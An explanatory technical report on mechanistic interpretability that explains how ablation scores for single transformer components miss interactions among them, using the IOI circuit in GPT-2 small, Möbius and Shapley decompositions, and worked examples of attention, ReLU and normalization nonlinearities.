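# Interactions among the components of neural networks, and what component-wise explanations miss

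## Components, behaviours and what it means to interact

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. In most of this work, a researcher studies one part at a time, disabling it and scoring it by how much some behaviour of the network deteriorates. The ranked scores then serve as the explanation.

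The procedure goes wrong when a behaviour depends on several parts jointly. If either of two parts can do the same job alone, disabling one changes nothing, so both score zero and the ranking omits parts the behaviour depends on. If the behaviour needs both parts, each gets full credit, and the scores add up to twice the effect of disabling both. Researchers call the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the individual scores an interaction. It can be positive or negative, and measuring it requires defining what counts as a part, what counts as the behaviour, and what disabling a part means.

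### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. At first this vector encodes only the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds its output to the vector.

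Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. At any depth it is a plain sum:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

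An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes weights over that position and the ones before it (the attention pattern) and takes the weighted average of what it reads there. It then multiplies the result by a matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. The heads of one layer work in parallel. They are usually coded by stacking their results and multiplying the stack by a single matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to adding each head's output separately.

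A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something, such as "this text is French". It need not line up with any neuron. Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

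In this report, heads, layers, neurons and features all count as components because a researcher can intervene on each of them separately. Some kinds are far more numerous than others. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of the evidence comes from, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines larger models, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test exhaustively, while 229,376 neurons form about 26 billion.

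Components add their outputs to a shared sum, but their effects on the answer do not necessarily add, because later components apply nonlinear functions to that sum.

### A behaviour and its score

In this field, a "behaviour" is a family of prompts together with a score for how well the model handles them. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which each prompt introduces two names and repeats one as the giver, and the correct continuation is the other name. For example, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

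In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a large set of such prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names. They scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out. Over 100,000 prompts the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, since many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to". Most work on IOI uses the logit difference, which compares only the two names.

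### Taking a component away

Ablating a component means replacing its output, while the model runs, with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. Researchers use three main replacements. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt drawn at random.

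*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over the reference prompts and its deviation from that average on the present prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Under the same split, resampling keeps the average and replaces the deviation with one from another prompt.

A component's average output can matter because later components may have come to rely on it as a constant. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they replaced outputs with their mean instead. They took the mean over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names, which removes information about both who is named and whether a name is repeated. A mean over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept the information about repetition,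 because every IOI prompt repeats a name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared ablation methods on every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small for the IOI task. They measured damage as the divergence of the ablated model's predictions from those of the intact model, and used as a baseline the constant replacement value that did the least damage. For the median component, this minimum was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% under resampling and 11.1% under zero ablation. All of these replacements withhold the same information, so the excess damage must have another cause. Li and Janson attribute it to "spoofing", in which the substituted value gives later layers misleading information or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. By these figures, most of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component comes from disturbance rather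 than lost information. Conclusions that rest on zero ablation alone therefore call for caution, including conclusions about interactions, because two disturbances can compound.

The way an ablation is coded can also change which heads appear important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the common shortcut of zeroing a head's channels in the attention layer's output. A matrix has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the zeros remove part of every head's contribution. On a controlled copying task, the shortcut's scores for individual heads were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

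A more selective alternative, activation patching, uses a chosen prompt instead of a random one. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is similar but does not elicit it. The model runs on one prompt while a component is given the value it had on the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Both are English statements about where a landmark is, so the patch changes only what depends on which landmark it is. Patching corrupted values into the clean run (noising) can give different results from patching clean values into the corrupted run (denoising).

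The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components a patching experiment can detect. For IOI, the corrupted prompt can make Mary the giver instead of John, or replace all the names so that none repeats. Patching a component that only detects whether some name occurs twice does nothing under the first corruption, because the component has the same output on both prompts. The second corruption changes that output, so patching can reveal the component's effect.

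For a given set of prompts, score and form of ablation, the damage D(S) of a set of components S is the intact model's score minus its score with everything in S ablated. Damage can be negative, since some components make the model worse at the task.

### The heads that solve the IOI task

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour back from the output to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. They called the result a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero, and the roles refer to the prompt about Mary and John.

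| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John", which the previous-token heads have marked |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
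| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and take over name-moving when the name movers are ablated |

The table's rows from the top through the name movers describe an algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John.

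The evidence is good for the name movers but weaker for some of the other groups. When Wang and colleagues made the three name movers attend to a name, each put that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have attention patterns so diffuse that Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy". The backup group is defined even more loosely. It consists of the eight heads outside every other group whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold once the name movers were removed, and only four of them closely resemble name movers.

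With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference, which is a good result. But the same paper also reports a search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For some sets, the two ended up as much as 3.09 apart, on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56. So the circuit does not fully explain the model's behaviour even on this one task. It also leaves out MLP layers, because the search that produced it covered only attention heads.

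It has nonetheless become the usual test bed. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, regard it as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, in part because Wang and colleagues ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones. Most published circuits come from methods that score components one at a time, so those circuits cannot be used to find what the methods miss.

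### Interaction between two components

For two components A and B, the interaction is the damage from ablating both, less the damage from ablating each alone:

interaction = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

The formula is easier to interpret when written as [D(A,B) − D(A)] − D(B). The bracketed term is the further damage from ablating B once A has been ablated, and D(B) is the damage from ablating B alone. Their difference is the change in B's importance when A is absent. Because the formula is symmetric, it is also the change in A's importance when B is absent. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same difference in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but apply it to the whole vector of logits instead of a single score.

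Three toy systems show the signs an interaction can have. Each system has two parts, and a part has the value 1 when present and 0 when ablated. In the first system, the score is the sum of the two values. In the second, the score is 1 if at least one part is present (an OR), and in the third, it is 1 only if both are (an AND).

| System | Intact score | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
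| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the sum, the single-component scores fully account for the damage from ablating both components. In the OR, each single score is zero, although ablating both components destroys the behaviour. This is redundancy, and the interaction in damage is positive. The AND is a case of joint dependence. Ablating either component destroys the behaviour, so ablating the other as well does no further damage, and the interaction is negative.

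The sign of an interaction reverses if one counts what restoring parts gains instead of what removing them loses. If both parts of the OR start out ablated, restoring A gains 1, restoring B gains 1, and restoring both still gains only 1, so the interaction in gains is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the AND, restoring either part alone gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, so the interaction in gains is +1. In general, if v(both), v(A), v(B) and v(none) are the scores with the named parts present, the interaction in gains is v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), and the interaction in damage is exactly minus that. Both conventions are in use, sometimes within a single paper. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measure for a pair of heads follows the damage convention, but their measure for one head against the rest of the model has the opposite sign. Signs here always refer to damage from removal.

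The IOI circuit has both negative and positive interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference, as expected in a chain where the later heads pass on what the earlier ones detect. Gong and colleagues found a positive interaction, in which ablating the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

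The labels "redundancy" and "joint dependence" apply only when both components help. Negative name movers do harm, and their interactions with the S-inhibition heads are positive without any redundancy. Ablating head 10.7, a negative name mover, improves the logit difference by 1.25 on its own, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is already ablated. The harm that 10.7 does therefore depends on 8.6, and this dependence gives the interaction the same sign as redundancy between two helpful components. One has to check each component's individual effect before interpreting the sign of their interaction.

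The size of an interaction also depends on the score used to measure it. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, and nothing else in the model favours either name. Measured by logit difference, the damage is 2 from removing either head and 4 from removing both, so the interaction is zero. If the score is instead the probability of the right name, counting only the two names, the intact model reaches 0.98, the model without one head 0.88, and the model without both 0.50. The single damages are then about 0.10 each and the joint damage is 0.48, so the same two heads have an interaction of +0.28. A claim that two components interact is therefore incomplete without both the score and the form of ablation.

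Interactions can also involve more than two components. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers after the first one at a time, GPT-2 small still did the task well. When they ablated them all together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now favoured the wrong name.

### Three meanings of "synergy"

Much writing on joint effects uses the word "synergy", and it covers at least three things that can come apart.

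In the first sense, synergy is a joint effect under intervention that exceeds the sum of the single effects. This is the same thing as interaction, but "synergy" is a worse term for it because whether the joint effect "exceeds" the sum depends on the choice of sign. If effects are counted as damage, there is synergy in an OR, where removing both inputs does more than the sum of removing each, whereas if they are counted as gains, the synergy is in an AND.

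In information theory, synergy is information about a target that several variables carry together but none carries alone. For example, if the target is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone gives any information about the target, but the two together determine it, so the pair carries one bit of synergy. This follows from the joint distribution of the variables, so no intervention is needed to establish it. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies the idea to the attention heads of language models and reports that ablating the heads that rank highest in synergy relative to redundancy changes the model's output more than ablating heads in random order.

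That is an empirical link between information and intervention, and no definition guarantees it. Consider a relay in which head A copies a bit from one position to another and head B copies it on to the output. Ablating either head or both breaks the behaviour, so all three damages are 1 and the interaction is −1, as in the AND. Yet A and B carry the same bit, so the information in the pair is perfectly redundant. Conversely, two heads may carry the two coin tosses while no later component reads either of them. Their synergy about the target is then one bit, but every damage is zero.

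In the third use, synergy, or more often emergence, means that a whole does something that surprises a person who knows its parts. Whether it is surprising depends on what the person knows. For example, someone who has only the single-ablation scores of an OR circuit will not expect it to fail when both parts are removed, but could predict this from the wiring diagram. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes tying such claims to the second meaning. This would at least replace a judgement that depends on the observer with a quantity that any two observers could compute from the same data.

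## Splitting a joint effect into single, pairwise and higher-order parts

The interaction between two components is what remains of their joint damage after one subtracts the two single damages. The same subtraction works for larger sets. For three components, one takes the damage from ablating all three and subtracts the three single damages and the three pairwise interactions. The remainder is the three-way interaction. Repeating this for larger and larger sets gives every set T of components a term of its own, I(T). The damage from ablating a set S is then the sum of the terms of its subsets:

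D(S) = Σ I(T), over all non-empty subsets T of S

The equation holds for any network, any score and any form of ablation, because I(T) is defined as what remains of T's joint effect after subtracting the terms for its smaller subsets.

### The Möbius formula, with three components

One can also compute I(T) directly from the damages:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(size of T − size of R) × D(R), over all subsets R of T

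Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. As Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, note, game theorists have their own name for the same terms, the dividends of a coalition. The damage of the empty set is zero, so for two components the formula gives the familiar D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B). For three it gives

I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

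The single damages are added back because each is part of two pairwise damages, so subtracting all the pairs removes it twice instead of once.

Suppose three attention heads are responsible for a logit difference of 3.0, and ablating them gives these (invented) damages:

| Heads ablated | Damage | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 1.2 | 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
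| A, C | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0 |
| A, B, C | 3.0 | 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.7 |

The right-hand column adds up to 3.0, the damage from ablating all three heads. The single damages add up to only 0.8.

Head C matters mainly when heads A and B are both ablated. Ablating C alone has an effect of 0.1, and C has no pairwise interaction with A or B. But when A and B are already ablated, ablating C adds 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 to the effect. A backup head that takes over only when two others have failed would produce this pattern, and a researcher who tested heads only singly and in pairs would miss it.

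Gong and colleagues prove a general result that makes such heads easier to find. Removing a set of components changes another component's effect by the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to members of that set. For C, the change is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, which is the sum of its pairwise terms with A and B (both zero) and the three-way term. Comparing C's effect before and after ablating A and B therefore gives the total without computing each term separately.

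A simpler calculation adds up the heads' direct effects. Because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, one can calculate how far each output directly pushes the model towards the right name and away from the wrong one, then sum these effects over any set of heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their direct effects, but does not assume that the sum equals the effect of intervening on the whole set, because the model's final normalization and later components can respond nonlinearly.

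### Shapley values and interaction indices

Even a small set of components has many interaction terms, so they are often compressed into one number per component. A common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the components are the members and the model's score is the earnings. One starts with every component ablated, restores them one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the gain in score when it is restored. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

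This rule is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four modest requirements, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) sets out. The values must add up to the total gain, interchangeable members must get equal values, and a member that never changes the score must get zero. If the score is the sum of two scores, each member's value must also be the sum of its values for the two.

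The Shapley values are the same for an AND and an OR of two components. In an AND, restoring the first component adds nothing and restoring the second adds 1. Each component comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. In an OR, restoring the first component adds 1 and restoring the second adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5. The Shapley values alone therefore don't show whether the behaviour needs both components or whether either one is enough.

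*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) explains that the Shapley value divides each Möbius term equally among the components in it. Counted by restoring components, the AND has a single term of 1 for the pair, so each component gets 0.5. The OR has a term of 1 for each component and −1 for the pair, so each component also gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the example with three heads, C gets 0.1 + 1.7/3, or about 0.67, while A gets 1.22 and B gets 1.12. C's value is much larger than the damage from removing C alone, which is an improvement, but it does not show that C matters mainly when A and B are both missing.

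*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-convex Games* argues that 0.5 is too low in cases like the OR, because forcing the values to add up to the total undervalues individual components when restoring them has a negative interaction. Either half of an OR can sustain the whole score alone. Whether 0.5 is too low depends on what it is used for. It is a reasonable share of the credit, but it poorly predicts what happens when one component is ablated or when only that component is left, since the score stays whole in both cases.

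A Shapley interaction index keeps the information that the Shapley value discards. For a pair, it measures how much the presence of one component changes the gain from restoring the other, averaged over which of the remaining components are present. With only two components, there is nothing to average over, so the index equals their interaction in gains, which is +1 for the AND and −1 for the OR.

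With three or more components, the average can combine very different situations. For heads A and C above, the interaction in gains is −1.7 if B stays ablated and 0 if B is present, so the index is −0.85. This value matches neither situation, though it does show that A and C interact, which their pairwise damage did not.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, derived the index from requirements similar to those for the Shapley value. However, its values for single components and pairs do not divide up the total score. For the AND, they add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, although the score is 1. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) therefore advises reading the index as extra information alongside the Shapley values, never as a share of the total.

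Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed an index whose terms do add up. The user chooses the largest set size to report, and the index folds the terms of all larger sets into the terms of that size. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Faith-Shap* that this favours the largest reported sets at the expense of smaller ones. They instead choose the reported terms that best approximate the score over all subsets. They also show that once interactions are included, the natural extensions of the four requirements no longer single out one index, which makes the dispute hard to settle. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) points out that both indices reduce to the Möbius terms if sets of every size are reported. The difference between them is therefore how they distribute the terms of sets too large to be reported.

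### Averaging over inputs

So far each component has been either present or replaced. Another way to split up a joint effect, closer to resample ablation, is to compare each part's actual value with the whole range of values it takes across a set of inputs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, worked out this version at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It applies to any function f of several variables. With two independent variables, the value f(x, y) on a particular input is the sum of four terms:

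- the mean, which is the average of f over all values of both variables
- the x term, which is the average of f with x held at its actual value, minus the mean
- the y term, found in the same way with y held fixed
- the pairwise term, which is whatever the first three leave over

If f = xy, with x = y = 3 on the present input and an average of 1 for each variable, the mean of f is 1 × 1 = 1. Holding x at 3 and averaging over y gives 3 × 1 = 3, so the x term is 3 − 1 = 2, and by symmetry the y term is also 2. The pairwise term is 9 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 4, which equals (3 − 1) × (3 − 1), the product of the two variables' differences from their averages. The mean and the three terms add up to the value of f, 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9. An explanation without the pairwise term would give 5.

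Ablating x by resampling it while y stays at 3 lowers the output from 9 to 3 on average, a damage of 6. Resampling y alone does the same damage, and resampling both does a damage of 8. The interaction in damage is 8 − 6 − 6 = −4, which is the pairwise term with its sign reversed. If y had been 0, resampling x would not have changed the output.

When the variables are correlated, the mean already contains part of their joint effect. Suppose x and y tend to be high together, with a covariance of 1. The average of xy is then 2 instead of 1, and the pairwise term falls from 4 to 3. The remaining pairwise term measures how far this input departs from the usual relation between x and y.

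XOR is the extreme case, in which all the variation in the output comes from the pairwise term. Its output is 1 if two binary inputs, x and y, differ and 0 if they match, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the mean output is 0.5. Holding x at either value and averaging over y also gives 0.5, so the x term is always zero, and the y term is zero for the same reason. The pairwise term is +0.5 when the inputs differ and −0.5 when they match.

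The result of an ablation experiment on XOR depends on the score. If the score is the raw output, resampling x causes damage of 0.5 when x and y differ and −0.5 when they match, so the average damage is zero. The average is also zero for resampling y or both, so the experiment detects no effect. If the score is whether the output is still correct, resampling x, y or both makes it wrong half the time. All three damages are then 0.5, and the interaction is −0.5.

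MacLeod and colleagues also decompose the average of f over a dataset, as opposed to its value on one input. For two variables, the joint term is the average of f when x and y come from the same input, minus the average when they come from different inputs. They call this the generalized covariance, since it is the ordinary covariance when f = xy. It depends on the data as well as on f. For XOR, it is zero when x and y are independent. If x = y throughout the dataset and 0 and 1 are equally common, XOR is always 0 when x and y come from the same input and averages 0.5 when they come from different inputs, so the joint term is −0.5. With three variables there are five terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into groups that are drawn from the same input.

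One can apply this to components by unrolling the network into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Resampling the copies whose paths run through a head then amounts to ablating that head.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris advise in a companion post, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" An explanation that predicts the output from only the mean and the single terms treats every other term as zero. For XOR, it predicts 0.5 on every input, which is always wrong. The post's example is a classifier that decides whether a sentence is French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely affects the result, even though the words together determine it.

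The warning applies when researchers use single-ablation scores to predict the effect of ablating several heads, or to dismiss heads that scored near zero. Both uses assume that the heads do not interact. Simply reporting that ablating one head lowers the score by 0.4 does not require that assumption. The post suggests a check that takes little compute: ablate a group together and compare the damage with the sum of the single damages. In the example with three heads, the joint damage is 3.0 and the sum is 0.8. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists but does not show where it is, and a match could also mean that several interactions cancel.

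### What an exact sum leaves open

For n components there are 2^n − 1 damages to measure and 2^n − 1 interaction terms, so the exact sum has as many terms as there are measurements. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit give about 67 million of each. The sum becomes an explanation only if most terms are negligible, which MacLeod and colleagues describe as a hope.

Some evidence supports that hope where the parts are words or sentences of the input. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masked random parts of film reviews and question-answering texts, and fitted the model's output with a small number of interactions. On long inputs, this reproduced the output up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. For example, in the phrase "never fails" from a favourable review, the separate scores count both words as positive and miss the double negative. The experiments did not test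 whether interactions among components such as heads or neurons are equally few.

Moreover, the number of terms depends on how one writes the sum. Kang and colleagues used Fourier terms, each of which depends only on whether the number of masked parts in some set is odd or even. For ten components that jointly implement a simple rule, the number of non-zero terms, leaving out the constant, is:

| Rule | Möbius terms, counted by restoring | Möbius terms, counted by ablating | Fourier terms |
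|---|---|---|---|
| AND (all ten needed) | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| OR (any one suffices) | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| XOR (an odd number present) | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

Every entry describes its rule exactly, so whether a model is found to have few or many interactions depends partly on the chosen form. Measurement error also matters, because a Möbius term for ten components adds and subtracts 1,024 measured scores. If their errors are independent and of equal size, the error in the term is 32 times that of one measurement. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on Möbius terms failed in practice because it amplified noise, which is why they switched.

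The terms also depend on what the present state is compared with. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) defines its interaction terms for the change between two chosen inputs, a baseline and a counterfactual. Changing either one can change all the terms. In the XOR example, with fixed values in place of averages, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives single terms of 1 and 1 and a pairwise term of −2. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives a term of 1 for x and zero for the others, so the same function shows no interaction.

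Even with the replacement values fixed, the split depends on whether the analysis starts from the intact model or the fully ablated one. With three or more components, this choice can determine whether a pair appears to interact at all, as with heads A and C above.

Finally, a sum of terms can match a model's score exactly without showing how the model computes it. Li and Zhang split the score into two parts, describe one by terms counted by restoring and the other by terms counted by ablating, and choose the split that makes the terms smallest in total. Every possible split reproduces the score exactly for every masked version of the input, so their choice rests on a preference for short explanations. That preference is sensible, but a network may not compute its answer in the way that is shortest to describe.

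Two components can interact even when their pairwise term is zero. If one part of a network computes A AND B, another computes A OR B, and the score adds the two results, then the score is 0 with neither component, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. A network in which A and B each independently contribute 1 has the same scores. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) makes the general point that a pairwise term is the difference between synergy and redundancy, which can both be present and cancel. Ablating A, B or both can't distinguish the two networks, because each ablation gives the same score in both. A researcher would have to examine what lies between those components and the output.

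## Where interactions come from inside a transformer

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and a plain sum produces no interaction. Two heads in the same layer therefore interact only if a later step responds nonlinearly to the sum. Transformers have such steps in their attention heads, their neurons, and the normalization before both.

Components in series can interact even when every step is linear. Suppose head A adds 1 directly to the score, and head B, one layer later, adds 3 plus twice A's output. The score is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Zero-ablating A lowers the score by 3, zero-ablating B lowers it by 5, and zero-ablating both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is 6 − 3 − 5 = −2. Either ablation removes the 2 that passes through both heads, so adding the two separate drops counts it twice.

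### Attention scores and patterns

An attention head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query at the present position and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. The score of a source position is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length d:

score = (W_Q x_present) · (W_K x_source) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores into the attention weights with which the head averages the values.

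The first nonlinearity is the product of query and key in the attention score. Each x is a sum of earlier outputs, so the score is a sum of products, one for each pairing of a query contribution with a key contribution. Suppose that, in a single direction, one earlier head contributes a to the query, another contributes b to the key, and everything else contributes a′ and b′. The score is then (a + a′)(b + b′), up to scaling, and the two heads' interaction under zero ablation is −ab. If a and b are both positive, this is joint dependence, since the ab term vanishes when either head is ablated. If two heads both write to the query, their effects on the score add.

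The softmax makes even those two heads interact, because raising one position's attention weight lowers the others'. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and two earlier heads each add 3 to the score of the correct one, which is otherwise 0. If the other position scores 0, the correct one gets a weight of 0.998 with both contributions, 0.953 with one, and 0.5 with neither, so the interaction is +0.41. If the other position scores 6, the weights are 0.5, 0.047 and 0.002, and the interaction is −0.41. The two contributions are therefore redundant when the other position's score is low and jointly necessary when it is high.

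Finally, the attention pattern multiplies the values. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives how a head's weighted average responds to a small change at one earlier position:

change in average = p × (change in value) + p × (value − average) × (change in score)

Here p is the attention weight on that position. The first term covers what the head moves, and the second covers where it attends. When p is close to 1, the average nearly equals that position's value, so the second term is close to zero. A method that scores components by such small changes would then give almost no credit to whatever made the head attend there so strongly.

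Freezing the attention patterns at their values from an ordinary run removes this multiplication. Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring normalization, the logits of a transformer without MLP layers are then a linear function of its tokens. This makes the model much easier to trace, but it leaves out how each pattern was produced, and much of the interaction arises there.

The product form also limits which interactions a single head can represent. In a one-layer model, a head that attends to an earlier word multiplies two factors, which are how well that word matches the present token and how strongly it suggests each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that continues "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". A head that makes both phrases more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They found many such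 errors in the weights of real one-layer models.

### Neurons as logic gates

The simplest common choice for a neuron's nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let a and b be the contributions of two earlier components, each 1 when the component is present and 0 when it is ablated. With the right constants, one or two neurons can compute all three of the rules discussed so far:

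| Components present | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | XOR: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND case, the two components have to reach a threshold together. In the OR case, the first component already brings the neuron to its minimum output, so the second has no effect.

Other inputs to a neuron can move it away from its threshold. Let a third component c also contribute 1, so that the neuron computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1) and outputs 2 when all three are present. Ablating any one of them lowers the output by 1, and ablating any two lowers it by 2, so no pair interacts. But ablating all three also lowers it by only 2, which gives a three-way interaction of −1. A researcher who tested every pair would conclude that the neuron adds its inputs, even though it is the AND gate from the table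 when c is absent.

GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Elhage and colleagues note that this function prevents them from tracing linear paths through MLP layers as they do through attention layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the more recent design that Khemais analyses, each neuron takes two different readings of the stream, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the results. The neuron therefore contains both a product, like the attention score, and a soft threshold.

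### A divisor that all components share

Before each attention or MLP layer reads the stream, the model rescales it. In the common variant called RMS normalization, the rescaled vector is

γ × x / √(mean of the squares of x + ε)

where γ is a learned list of weights, one for each number in x, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2's layer normalization first subtracts the average of the numbers in x, a step that is linear. The division is not linear, because every component that has written to the stream affects the size of x.

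Suppose head A writes a vector of length 3 in the direction that a later component reads, and head B writes one of length 4 at right angles to it. The stream then has length 5. If we ignore constants, normalization divides by this length, so the later component reads 3/5 = 0.6. Without B, it would read 3/3 = 1, so B lowers the reading by 0.4 even though it writes nothing in the direction being read. Without A, the reading is zero with or without B. The damage is therefore 0.6 from removing A, −0.4 from removing B and 0.6 from removing both, which gives an interaction of 0.6 − (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.4.

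Normalization therefore links components with unrelated tasks, and the link is strongest for those that add large vectors to the residual stream. Ablating such a component magnifies the outputs of the remaining components, which is one cause of self-repair, the partial recovery of a behaviour after an ablation. Even two heads in the final layer can interact this way, although only that layer's MLP reads their outputs, because there is a last normalization just before the logits.

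### How two heads make an induction head

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can feed a later one. In query composition the later head uses the earlier head's output to form its query, in key composition to form its keys, and in value composition to form its values. The IOI circuit has all three. The S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries, the previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys, and the duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads' values.

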